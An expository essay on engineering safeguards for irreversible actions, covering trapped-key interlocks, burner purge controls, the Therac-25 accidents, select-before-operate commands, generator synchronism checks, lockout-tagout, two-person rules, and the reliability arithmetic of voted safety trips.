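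In a trapped-key interlock, key A stays in the breaker until the breaker is locked open. Key A then unlocks the disconnector, which releases key B once it is open. Key B unlocks the earthing switch, which releases key C once it is closed, and key C opens the door. Each lock holds the key inserted into it until the next key is returned, and the door holds key C until someone shuts and locks it. The technician can therefore complete the four steps only in this order, and must reverse them to restore the supply, so nobody can close the breaker while the door is open.

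These locks work without electricity or software. But a spare key in a manager's drawer defeats them, and they may not cover a second cable feeding the same equipment. They also show only the handles' positions, so technicians still test for voltage before they touch anything.

### Air before fire

If a valve leaks or the burner fails to light in a gas boiler, unburnt gas collects in the furnace and the next spark can set off an explosion. Burner controls therefore use a purge permissive, which blocks ignition until a fan has blown air through the furnace for long enough to clear the gas.

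In a typical sequence, the control first checks that the fuel valves are shut and that the airflow switch reads "no air" while the fan is off. This catches a switch that has stuck, or that somebody has wired permanently to "air". The fan then starts, and a timer runs while the switch shows sufficient flow and resets if the flow drops. When the time is up, the control allows a spark and a little gas. If a detector sees no flame within a few seconds, the valves close and the purge starts again.

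The purge time depends on how quickly air dilutes the gas. If the air mixes perfectly, the share of gas left after *n* complete changes of air is e^(−n). A furnace full of pure methane falls to about 5 per cent, the lowest concentration that can explode, after three changes, and to 0.7 per cent after five. If the furnace holds 40 cubic metres and the fan delivers one cubic metre a second, five changes take 200 seconds. Real furnaces have corners where air mixes badly, so the control needs a minimum flow as well as a minimum time. This requires an airflow switch as well as a timer, because a timer measures only elapsed time.

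### What the devices have in common

All these devices compare a few physical states with a short list of permitted ones, and a person with a diagram can work out what they will do. This simplicity also makes them coarse. For example, the purge delays a start by more than three minutes even if the furnace is already clean.

Mechanical and relay interlocks sit close to the equipment, so little can go wrong between the check and the action. They also do not depend on why someone is giving the command. An operator who is restarting a boiler for the third time in a freezing building has a good reason to hurry, and may be sure that the gas has cleared. The interlock works the same way for this operator as for a careless or malicious one. A two-person rule, by contrast, adds another person's judgement, which the same good reason might sway.

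Finally, the device cannot be altered in the normal course of work by the person it restrains. A signaller working the levers cannot recut a notch in the locking bed. Many computer-based interlockings, which have replaced relays since the 1980s, keep their rules in memory that is deliberately hard to change. This feature is the most easily lost. American records of machinery accidents include many in which an operator had deliberately bypassed an interlock to reach the machine.

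### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine in which software took over most of the interlocks' work. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right parts into the beam for each mode. The basic hazard was that the strong beam might come on without the target and filter in its path. Earlier machines had used electromechanical interlocks to confirm the turntable's position, but on the Therac-25 the computer both moved the turntable and checked its position.

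AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification. Six patients then received doses far above the normal single dose of around 200 rads.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, possibly twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
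| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April |

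In both Tyler accidents, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the slip and changed it to "e" for electrons. She typed quickly and finished within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Because of a coding error, the part of the program that set the beam did not register the correction, but the part that moved the turntable did. The strong beam for X-rays therefore came on with the turntable in the electron position.

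The console showed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose far below the prescription, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so in the first of these accidents the operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the patient received a second burst while getting up to find help. The room's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised the typing with the operator until they could reproduce the fault.

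As an immediate remedy, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the "up" arrow key and tape over the switch beneath it. This blocked one way of reaching the dangerous state, but nine months later an operator at Yakima reached it by a different route.

The Therac-25's program checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on each pass through its set-up routine, which it repeated several hundred times before a treatment. A byte cannot hold a number above 255, so the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" during one of these passes, and the beam came on at full energy with the turntable in a position meant only for a lamp and a mirror. The program had allowed the beam because it had found no fault, even though it had not checked for one. A relay circuit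 of the railway type would have kept the beam off until it received a signal that the turntable was in place.

Nobody established what caused the first three overdoses. After the accident at Hamilton, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not make the switch fail. It then told hospitals that its repair had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not add one until after the sixth overdose.

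### The Therac-20 as a comparison

The older Therac-20 shared some of its software with the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his Therac-20, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began to use it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment data were triggering the same software error. When this happened on the Therac-20, separate protective circuits that monitored the beam kept it from turning on, so the error harmed nobody.

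The same fault killed two people on a machine without the hardware interlocks and blew fuses on a machine with them. This comparison is close to a natural experiment, and it shows that a safeguard can stop a dangerous command even when nobody knows about the fault that caused it.

Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 can't show how often hardware interlocks succeed, because the comparison concerns one fault and the machines differed in other ways. Nobody reported whether the Yakima error was present in the Therac-20. The case also doesn't prove that an interlock must be hardware. Railways have put interlocking rules into software for decades. The Therac-25's checks were part of the same complicated program they were supposed to guard, and they might have worked much better in a small, separate computer.

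AECL's later changes are further evidence for the interlocks. After the Tyler accidents, the company designed a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. Until then, the machine had needed three high readings in a row before shutting off, which took 0.3 seconds. According to Leveson and Turner, an AECL manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, which hospitals had not yet received, would have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima. This is plausible because the circuit would respond to an excessive pulse whatever error caused it, but it is one manager's opinion, and the planned changes also included software.

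Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, since the same flaws were harmless in the Therac-20 and deadly in the Therac-25. AECL had relied on its code's record, but the Therac-20's good record was partly due to its interlocks. The Therac-25's software also worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and the company mistook this reliability for safety (Leveson, *Medical Devices*).

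Those interlocks also helped hide the error. The fuses in Chicago had been blowing since the university acquired the machine, but this was only a nuisance, so nobody traced it to the software until after patients had died in Texas.

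## How are irreversible steps held until they are confirmed?

An interlock works only on conditions that a device can sense. In a power grid, operators switch equipment they cannot see, on lines where a repair crew may be at work, and no sensor shows whether everyone has climbed down. Grid engineers therefore divide many consequential actions into several steps, so that a person or a device has a chance to catch a mistake before the irreversible step.

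### Select, then operate

A control centre opens and closes circuit breakers in distant substations by sending messages to a computer on site. Many electric and water utilities use a protocol called DNP3 for this. In DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005), the control centre's computer is the master and the remote one is the outstation. The master can send a command as a single message, known as direct-operate, or it can use select-before-operate. Software Toolbox's *TOP Server 6 DNP Advanced Operations*, a software manual, describes the longer sequence. To open breaker 12, it would run as follows:

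1. The master sends a select message that contains the device and the action: breaker 12, open.
2. The outstation stores the message, starts a timer and sends back an identical copy. Nothing moves yet.
3. The master compares the copy with the original.
4. If they match, the master sends an operate message with the same contents.
5. The outstation compares this message with the stored one. If they match and the timer is still running, it opens the breaker.

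Suppose a fault changes output number 12 to 13. If this happens in the select message, the copy sent back to the master also contains 13, so the master doesn't send the operate message and the selection expires. If it happens in the operate message, the outstation finds a mismatch and refuses the command. DNP3 already protects against noise on the line with two check bytes for every 16 bytes of data, so the comparisons matter most for errors inside the computers, such as faulty memory. They don't catch wiring errors, so if an installer has connected output 12 to breaker 13, every comparison succeeds and the wrong breaker opens.

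An operator who clicks on the wrong breaker can catch the mistake only if the screen shows the selection and waits for another click. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) describes separate commands for selecting and operating as an option. If the software sends both messages after one click, the operator has no chance to correct the mistake before the operate message is sent.

Under DNP3, the next request after a select must be the operate, so AVEVA's software stops polling the outstation while it waits for the operator's second click, and the other readings from that site go out of date. The timer limits this wait, to 10 seconds on a relay described in ManualsLib's *DNP Ethernet Protocol Settings*. In Elipse's *Handling write commands with DNP Slave driver*, an operate message that arrives too late gets a different error code from one with no select before it, so the operator can tell whether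 the link was slow or the select was missing.

IEC 61850, an international standard for communication in substations, has a similar sequence with a reservation added. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, selecting a breaker reserves it for one sender until the command ends or the time runs out, so two operators cannot send it opposite commands. The standard also has a version with "enhanced security". According to a relay manual on ManualsLib, this version supervises the selection, the command and the equipment's final position, and an error at any stage ends the sequence. Checking the position avoids the flaw in the Three Mile Island indicator light, which showed only that the valve had received its command. NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) points out that "enhanced security" here has nothing to do with cyber security.

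None of these comparisons shows that this is the right moment to act. If a dispatcher closes breaker 12 while a crew is repairing the line behind it, the message is still correct in every detail. The timer doesn't prevent this either, because it only limits how old a command can be when it takes effect, and the crew may have been on the line since long before the command was sent.

### Joining a generator to the grid

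The right moment to close a generator's breaker lasts less than a second. The voltage of the North American grid rises and falls 60 times a second. A generator that is running but not yet connected produces its own voltage wave, whose timing depends on the position of its rotor. Engineers measure the mismatch between the two waves as a phase difference *d*, where a full cycle is 360 degrees.

If both waves have the same peak voltage V, the voltage across the open breaker is the difference between them:

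V sin(ωt + d) − V sin(ωt) = 2V sin(d/2) cos(ωt + d/2)

Here *t* is time and ω is the rate at which the voltage alternates. The difference is a wave with a peak of 2V sin(d/2). When the breaker closes, this voltage drives a current through the generator, its transformer and the grid, whose reactance, a kind of resistance to alternating current, limits the current. In *Practices for Generator Synchronizing Systems* (IEEE PSRC, 2024), a working group of the engineering association IEEE gives an example where the reactances add up to 0.333 on a scale that sets the generator's rated voltage and current to 1. Dividing the voltage by 0.333 gives the current. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, 2022) estimates the greatest torque as sin d + 2 sin(d/2), all divided by the same total reactance.

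| Phase difference | Voltage across the breaker | Current (rated = 1) | Torque (rated = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17V | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 60° | 1.00V | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 120° | 1.73V | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 180° | 2.00V | 6.0 | 6.0 |

At 10 degrees, the torque is about what the shaft carries at full load. At 180 degrees, the current exceeds that of a short circuit at the generator's terminals, which would be 5 on this scale. Manufacturers brace the windings to withstand such a short circuit. The torque is highest at 120 degrees, because the grid is then both braking the rotor and pulling it into phase.

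Reopening a breaker after a bad closing does not repair a twisted shaft, and it may not be possible straight away. A breaker interrupts alternating current when the current passes through zero. After a bad closing, the current can be so lopsided that it doesn't reach zero for several cycles, and a breaker that opens during that time may fail catastrophically. Over ten years, the Canadian utility BC Hydro lost five fairly new 500-kilovolt breakers when they opened under lopsided currents. Its engineers considered opening such breakers automatically after a bad closing but rejected the idea as a safety risk.

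IEEE PSRC reports that a bad closing in December 2020 damaged the rotor of a large steam turbine generator, which was out of service for 98 days at a cost of about $16 million. Smaller errors gradually shorten the shaft's life without visible external damage.

Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory deliberately caused this damage in the 2007 Aurora test. They repeatedly opened the breaker of a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator and closed it again out of step with the grid. The shocks broke up the rubber coupling between the engine and the generator, then wrecked the engine. The researchers wanted to show what an attacker could do, but EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) notes that a switching mistake could have the same effect.

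### The synchronism check

To prevent such mistakes, engineers put a synchronism-check relay in the circuit that closes the breaker. The relay measures the voltage on both sides of the breaker and closes its contact only when the two nearly match. Current has to pass through both this contact and the operator's switch to reach the closing coil, so the breaker stays open if the operator turns the switch at the wrong moment.

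Generators built to IEEE standards can tolerate a phase difference of up to 10 degrees, a frequency difference of up to 0.067 hertz and a voltage up to 5 per cent above the grid's. At the maximum frequency difference, the phase difference changes by 24 degrees a second, so the generator is in phase with the grid once every 15 seconds and stays within 10 degrees for about 0.8 seconds each time.

An operator decides when to close the breaker by watching a synchroscope, a dial whose pointer shows the phase difference and stands at twelve o'clock when the waves coincide. An automatic synchroniser can time the closing more consistently, and sends its command slightly early to allow for the time the breaker takes to close. The check relay only blocks closing at a bad moment, so it can be simpler than a synchroniser. However, IEEE PSRC advises against one older type of check relay, which infers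 the frequency difference from how long the phase difference stays within the permitted range instead of measuring it directly.

Some plants also have a mechanical safeguard against connecting the wrong machine. Each generator has its own synchronising switch, but the plant has only one removable handle for all of them, so operators can synchronise only one generator at a time. James Annett's railway key worked on the same principle.

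During a blackout, the grid has no voltage to compare, so a plant that has to restart it needs a way around the check. In IEEE PSRC's design, this bypass works only if the instruments show a dead line and the operator has asked for a dead closing. The operator's request matters because a blown fuse in the measuring circuit can make a live line look dead.

### Two closings at BC Hydro

In December 2021, BC Hydro was returning a large hydroelectric generator to service after replacing its transformer and modernising its controls. The crew had to test a backup arrangement that connected the generator through a 500-kilovolt breaker. For this, an installer had fitted a small transformer that passed a voltage measurement to the synchronising panel. The terminal labels were hard to see, so he relied on the wiring drawing, which had two of the terminals swapped, and he connected the transformer backwards.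 As a result, voltage waves that were exactly opposed appeared at the panel to coincide.

The automatic synchroniser, the synchroscope and the synchronism-check relay all took their measurements from this one transformer. On 3 December the synchroniser closed the breaker about 180 degrees out of phase, and the check relay permitted it. Another generator at the plant shut down at once. The crew investigated that shutdown, found a real error in the other machine's control program and took it for the explanation. They also suspected the breaker had closed at a somewhat bad angle.

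So on 7 December, to connect the generator more gently, an operator closed the breaker by hand exactly when the synchroscope indicated. This connected the generator to the grid exactly 180 degrees out of phase. The current peaked at 232,000 amperes, more than eight times the normal peak. Nagpal and colleagues put the torque at nearly four times the rated value, compared with 2.3 times when lightning struck a line near the plant in 2018.

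Several of the generator's protective relays registered a disturbance, but none tripped, because they were designed to detect other faults. BC Hydro had a scheme for detecting out-of-phase closings, but it covered only the generator's usual breaker. The crew noticed nothing and ran the machine for another 30 hours. They became suspicious only when they looked at the recordings, which showed a disturbance far too large for a well-timed closing. Extensive tests found no damage, though the engineers could not say how much the two closings had shortened the machine's life.

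The plant had a person, an automatic device and a relay that looked independent to confirm the step. On 7 December, a single reversed connection gave all three false information, so a more careful operator would have done no better.

### Keeping equipment off until someone comes

Switching equipment back on after a serious fault is often the dangerous step. Grid engineers guard against it with a lockout relay. When a fault trips this relay at a generator, the relay opens the breakers, shuts off steam to the turbine and latches in that position. According to *Auxiliary and Lockout (86) Relays*, no one can close the breakers again until someone turns the relay's handle back at the panel. Even an operator in a distant control room who is certain the alarm was false must send someone, who can then look for smoke, leaking oil or a damaged winding.

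Holding a step until it is confirmed makes an outage longer when nothing is wrong. NERC's *Lockout Relay Component Failure Causes Misoperation* (2020), a bulletin from the North American grid's reliability organisation, describes a lockout relay that tripped because of a faulty circuit board in its illuminated nameplate. The relay disconnected two healthy 345-kilovolt lines and a transformer, and staff had to travel to the substation to find out why.

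People who work on the equipment need more protection than this, because one mistaken command could kill them. The manual on controlling hazardous energy from the US Bureau of Reclamation (2019), which runs hydroelectric dams, covers written switching programmes, work permits and personal locks.

A switching order is a numbered list of operations for taking a piece of equipment out of service or bringing it back. One person typically writes it and another reviews it before any switching begins. The operator then carries it out one line at a time, checking the label on each device against the order. Planning the steps beforehand, away from the equipment, leaves the operator with a simpler task, but the operator may then carry out any mistake left in the list.

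A permit to work records which equipment a crew may work on, what they may do and how somebody has isolated it from every source of energy. The person responsible for the plant issues the permit, and the crew's leader signs to accept it and signs again when everyone is clear. Until then, operators must not return the equipment to service. But the permit is only a document, so an operator who doesn't know about it can still close the breaker.

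Lockout-tagout provides the physical barrier. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the switch or valve that cuts off the energy, attaches a tag with their name and keeps the key. If five people are inside a turbine, the switch carries five padlocks and cannot move until all five have come out and removed them, so nobody has to count the workers or judge whether the work is finished. Before starting work, they also test for voltage or try to start the machine, in case the locks are on the wrong switch.

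US workplace rules let an employer remove the lock of a worker who has gone home with the key. The employer must first verify that the worker is not on site and try to contact them, and must make sure they know the lock has been removed before they start work again. Without a rule like this, supervisors would cut locks off anyway, but the rule brings back the human judgement that the padlock had removed.

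Locks can also fail because of an oversight. IEEE PSRC mentions a lockout-tagout error that caused an electrical fault while engineers were testing a generating plant with power from the grid. The plant's protective relays were in service and prevented significant damage.

### Separating authority from ability

Nuclear weapons have the strictest safeguards of this kind, because a single unauthorised act could be catastrophic. The US military's two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or its critical controls. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn them at the same time.

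Two people can still conspire or make the same mistake, and neither the rule nor the switch helps if someone steals the weapon. The permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon, addresses these cases by blocking the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy approved such locks in 1962 for US weapons assigned to NATO forces, some of which were held by small detachments at allied bases. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

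The crew has the weapon but not the code to arm it, which is controlled by superiors who have no weapon at hand. This is a stronger arrangement than the usual approval step, where the person asking for permission could go ahead without it, as when an operator ignores a switching order and closes the breaker. A crew without the code cannot arm the weapon, even if they are sure they should.

A legitimate order may fail if the code does not arrive. Nuclear planners accept some of that risk. It would often be unacceptable in a chemical plant, because the plant could be destroyed while an operator waits for head office to approve opening a relief valve. Industry therefore reserves such locks mainly for steps that can safely wait, such as restoring power or entering a machine.

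### How much a second checker adds

Most confirmation in industry relies on a second person checking the first person's work. Suppose an electrician reverses a connection in one job out of 100, and a checker misses one in ten of these errors. If their mistakes are independent, one job in 1,000 goes into service with the error.

In their 1983 handbook on human reliability in nuclear plants, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann assumed that a person doing a routine check would miss one error in ten with written instructions and one in five without them. These figures rest largely on expert judgement, so they are better for comparing checking arrangements than for predicting accidents.

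Swain and Guttmann also proposed a correction for checkers who are not independent. If a checker working independently would miss an error with probability N, a high degree of dependence raises this to (1 + N)/2. When N is 10 per cent, the dependent checker misses 55 per cent of errors instead of 10 per cent, and about one job in 180 goes into service with a reversed connection.

This happened at BC Hydro. Before the first closing, the crew had carried out a test that should have exposed the reversed connection. The worker's handwritten sheet had readings for one side of the small transformer but none for the other. Someone then copied the results into an electronic report, using the previous generator's report as a template, and the template's perfect readings remained where the new ones were missing. A reviewer passed the report. The reviewer may have read every line carefully, but the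 false readings looked just as true ones should, and the reviewer was checking the document rather than the panel, where the error was.

Checks can also lose their independence when everyone has correct information. A checker who trusts an experienced colleague may look less closely, and the colleague may be less careful because a check is coming. Adding a third signature can make both problems worse.

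Repetition also weakens checks. In the original design of the Therac-25, operators set up the treatment in the room and then typed the same data at the console, so that the computer could compare the two. Operators complained that this took too long. According to Leveson and Turner, the manufacturer changed the program so that pressing the return key copied each value across. Operators could then confirm the treatment with a quick series of keystrokes, without looking at the prescription. One therapist also reported that her clinic's machine stopped for minor dose problems about 40 times on some days, so operators became used to pressing "proceed".

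Approving every request is a reasonable response to experience. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who approves them all is right 999 times, saves a lot of time, and may work for years before anything corrects the habit. The same is true of people who approve the actions of AI agents. Asking for confirmation only before the steps that matter helps, because each request is then more likely to deserve attention.

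A check is also more reliable if the checker does something whose result would be different if the first person were wrong. For checks that involve taking a separate measurement, Swain and Guttmann lowered their estimate of the chance of a miss to one in 100. IEEE PSRC recommends such a test whenever anyone has disturbed a synchronising circuit, even by disconnecting two wires. Engineers feed both sides of the circuit from the same source, so the two waves must coincide. The synchroscope should then point to twelve o'clock, but with BC Hydro's transformer in the circuit it would have pointed to six.

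## How does a separate protection system overrule the controller?

At BC Hydro, one reversed connection defeated both the automatic synchroniser and the relay meant to check it. Process engineers guard against such shared faults by giving the protection system its own sensors, logic and way of stopping the process.

### From sensor to shutdown valve

The simplest trip on the petrol tank closes the inlet valve, but that valve may be the part that has failed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe a stronger arrangement with a second level sensor, a dedicated logic solver and a separate shutdown valve. If the shutdown valve is in the same pipe as the inlet valve, fuel flows only while both are open. The controller has no connection to the shutdown valve. When the level reaches the high-high mark, the logic solver cuts the current to the shutdown valve and a spring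 closes it. This stops the flow even if the controller is still commanding the inlet valve to open, so the protection system does not need to correct the controller or find out what went wrong.

The general international standard for such systems is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires companies to keep the ordinary control system independent enough that it cannot compromise the protection system. The two may exchange information, for example to show operators on their usual screen whether the trip has acted. But a fault in an ordinary function must not disable a safety function, and access to reprogram ordinary functions must not allow anyone to disable safety functions.

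The current edition has a more specific rule about shared devices, which HSE quotes in its notice on the vapour recovery unit. If the failure of one device could both create a demand on the protection system and disable it, the control and protection systems may not share that device unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. A level gauge that feeds both the controller and the trip is one such device. In the vapour recovery unit, the overfill protection, the over-temperature protection and the emergency shutdown all depended on the control system, so its failure could have disabled all three.

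### Two out of three

A level sensor can miss a real high level, or it can report one that doesn't exist and cause a spurious trip. Adding a second sensor and letting either one trip the valve makes a missed overfill less likely, but doubles the number of spurious trips. If both sensors have to agree, spurious trips become rare, but the failure of either sensor disables the protection.

A compromise is to use three sensors and close the valve when any two signal a high level. One sensor can then miss a high level without causing an overfill, or signal one falsely without causing a shutdown. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years and a technician repairs it within a day. Two independent false signals would overlap about once in 6,000 years, although a shared cause such as a power dip could produce two at once much sooner.

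Nuclear engineers adopted this arrangement early. Breckon and Collins, in *Control and Safety in the Operation of the NRX and NRU Reactors*, describe how the protection of NRX, a Canadian research reactor that started up in 1947, changed over its first 14 years. In the original design, any single monitoring instrument could shut the reactor down, and so could a fault in that instrument. The reactor tripped 275 times a year. Part of the circuit was also not fail-safe, because its relays needed current to signal a fault and could not do so after a power failure.

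The rods that stopped the reaction were unreliable as well. Compressed air drove them into the core through close-fitting tubes, where they jammed about once a month. After some jammed during an accident in 1952, the engineers developed rods that fell under gravity when the current to a clutch stopped. They also added a second way to stop the reactor, by opening valves beneath it to drain out the heavy water that the reaction needs. Either method could shut the reactor down on its own.

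In 1958 the engineers triplicated the instruments and arranged them in three channels. A danger signal in one channel sounded an alarm, and signals in two shut the reactor down. By 1961 the number of stoppages had fallen to 63 a year. This two-out-of-three voting was not the only cause. The engineers had also automated the control of reactor power, which made one frequent kind of trip rare, and had earlier disabled some less important trips at low power.

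Voting also made testing easier. Technicians could take one channel out of service for testing while the reactor ran, because the other two still protected the reactor. They tested the power-control channels and the associated trips daily for a year, found very few faults and changed to weekly tests.

NRX did not fully separate protection from control. Three of the six valves that drained the heavy water also regulated the reactor's power, and the start-up control electronics contained some of the trips. In the 1960s, Canada's nuclear regulator required new reactors to have a shutdown system independent of the control system. Boyd's *Containment and Siting Requirements in Canada* explains the reasoning with numerical limits. Dangerous faults in the process equipment should occur no more than once in three years. The protective devices should be out of action for no more than 0.003 of the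 time, about 26 hours a year, and the same limit applies to the containment around the reactor.

If these failures are independent, their probabilities multiply. A dangerous fault would coincide with failed protection at most once in 1,000 years, and with failed protection and failed containment about once in 330,000 years. Nobody could confirm the last figure by watching a reactor, but according to Boyd, the regulator chose limits that operators could confirm separately within a few years. Independence is harder to observe, and the regulator did not rely on it completely. It also required designers to analyse what would happen if the reactor failed to shut down.

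### The arithmetic of hidden failures

When a controller fails, the level in the tank usually goes wrong and someone notices. A protection system does nothing in normal operation, so a failed one looks the same as a working one until a demand arrives or a technician runs a proof test. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the protection will be in a failed state when a demand arrives at a random moment, which equals the average share of time it spends in that state.

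Let L be the rate of hidden dangerous failures in one channel and T the time between proof tests. Just after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is zero. It then rises steadily, reaching about Lt after a time t and LT just before the next test. The average is half of that:

PFD of one channel = LT/2

If L is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and technicians test the channel once a year (T = 8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0088. The tank is therefore unprotected, without anyone knowing, for an average of 77 hours a year. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with this failure rate would on average pass 56 annual tests before failing one. A single depot therefore cannot learn the failure rate from its own records and has to rely on data from many similar devices.

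With two-out-of-three voting, the protection fails when any two channels have failed. If each channel fails at rate L, the chance that both channels in a given pair have failed by time t is about (Lt)². There are three possible pairs, so the total is about 3(Lt)². The average of t² over the interval T between tests is T²/3, so the average probability that the protection has failed is about (LT)².

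This would be the whole answer if the channels failed independently. To allow for common-cause failures, engineers assume that some share b of each channel's failures disables all three at once. These failures behave like those of a single channel with the rate bL, so they add bLT/2:

PFD of two out of three = (LT)² + bLT/2

If b is 5 per cent, independent failures contribute 0.00031 and common-cause failures 0.00044, for a total of about 0.00074. Voting makes the trip 12 times more reliable, compared with 29 times if there were no common-cause failures. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the 5 per cent of failures that the channels share, and a fourth sensor could remove only the risk from independent failures.

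The standards sort protection functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that plants rarely need, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. For functions in constant or frequent use, it depends on the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour in constant use |
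|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

By PFD alone, the single channel falls within SIL 2 and the voted design within SIL 3.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that L stays constant, that the channels are identical, and that technicians test them all at the same time, find every fault and leave the equipment as good as new. Lundteigen and Rausand multiply L by (1 − b) in the first term to avoid counting common-cause failures twice. In the example, this changes the result only from 0.00074 to 0.00072.

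Ignoring repairs can matter much more. In another of their examples, a pair of channels has a PFD of 0.000026 from hidden failures. If the plant keeps running without protection during month-long repairs, they add about 0.0015, nearly 60 times as much.

The voting formula also covers only the voted part. The PFD of the whole function is roughly the sum of the PFDs of the sensors, the logic and the final elements, so the figure of 0.00074 for three voted sensors describes the whole function only if the logic and the valves add almost nothing. If the sensors close a single valve with the same failure rate as one sensor, the valve adds 0.0088 and the function drops back to SIL 2. A second shutdown valve in the same pipe helps, because either valve can stop the flow. The pair adds about 0.00054 and brings the total to 0.0013, which is still just short of SIL 3.

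A low PFD is not enough to achieve a SIL either, because IEC 61508 also has rules about redundancy. *Concepts and Requirements*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), gives the example of a smart sensor, which has built-in software, where 85 per cent of failures are either safe or detected by the sensor's self-tests. Under one of the two routes in the standard, a single such sensor can reach at most SIL 1, and a two-out-of-three group at most SIL 2. Both are one level lower than the formulas give for our tank. The rule compensates for doubtful failure data and incomplete models.

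Finally, the arithmetic covers only equipment failures. If an engineer sets the trip point too high, all three channels can pass every test and the tank will still overflow. IEC 61511 acknowledges that engineers can often assess such systematic causes only by judgement. This omission is serious because faulty specifications were the largest group in HSE's collection of 34 incidents.

The best evidence on common-cause failures comes from reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* draws on about 15,000 event reports from 1984 to 1995. It estimates that the automatic protection in one common design would fail 2.2 times in 100,000 demands, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 5.7. Common-cause failures account for about 95 per cent of that estimate.

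This is consistent with the 5 per cent in the tank example, which is a share of each channel's failures, because the 95 per cent is a share of the whole system's failures. Good redundancy prevents most system failures from independent causes, so those that remain are mainly common-cause failures.

Nearly half of the estimated risk came from one type of circuit card, with one card in each of the two redundant halves of the system. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, although staff found the fault before the reactor returned to power. The operators' ability to shut the reactor down by hand reduced the estimate by about three quarters, mainly because the manual signal bypasses these cards. The estimate comes from a model built on component data, and the analysts found few significant common-cause events to base it on.

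### Layers of protection at the tank

Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified method for deciding how reliable a trip has to be. An analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, multiplies this by the chance that each independent safeguard fails, and compares the result with a target.

Suppose the petrol tank has 0.1 upsets a year, meaning that filling fails to stop when it should once in ten years. An alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to stop the flow one time in ten. The trip is the last layer of protection. The company will tolerate one overfill in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year.

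| Trip | Upsets a year | Alarm response fails | Trip fails | Overfills a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0088 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two out of three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00074 | 0.74 × 10⁻⁵ |

The single channel misses the target by a factor of nearly nine, while the voted design's result is about a quarter below it. Including the pair of shutdown valves in the calculation raises the voted design's result to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so it narrowly misses the target as well.

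### How much an ordinary control system may claim

Under IEC 61511, a company that has not built its control system to the standard may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is about one failure in 11 years. The example's rate of 0.1 upsets a year is therefore close to the lowest an analyst may use for failures of an ordinary controller, even if the company believes its controller is much better.

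A similar limit applies when the control system helps to protect the plant. The 2003 edition requires the risk reduction claimed for the control system to be below ten. The 2016 edition, which US standards committee member Ed Marszal discusses in a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, allows claims of up to and including ten. To claim more, a company has to design the control system to the requirements for protection systems. SIL 1 begins at a risk reduction of ten, so the limit keeps ordinary controllers out of the SIL bands.

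The limit applies even though a particular controller may well perform better, because the company has not designed, tested and documented it in a way that would justify relying on that performance.

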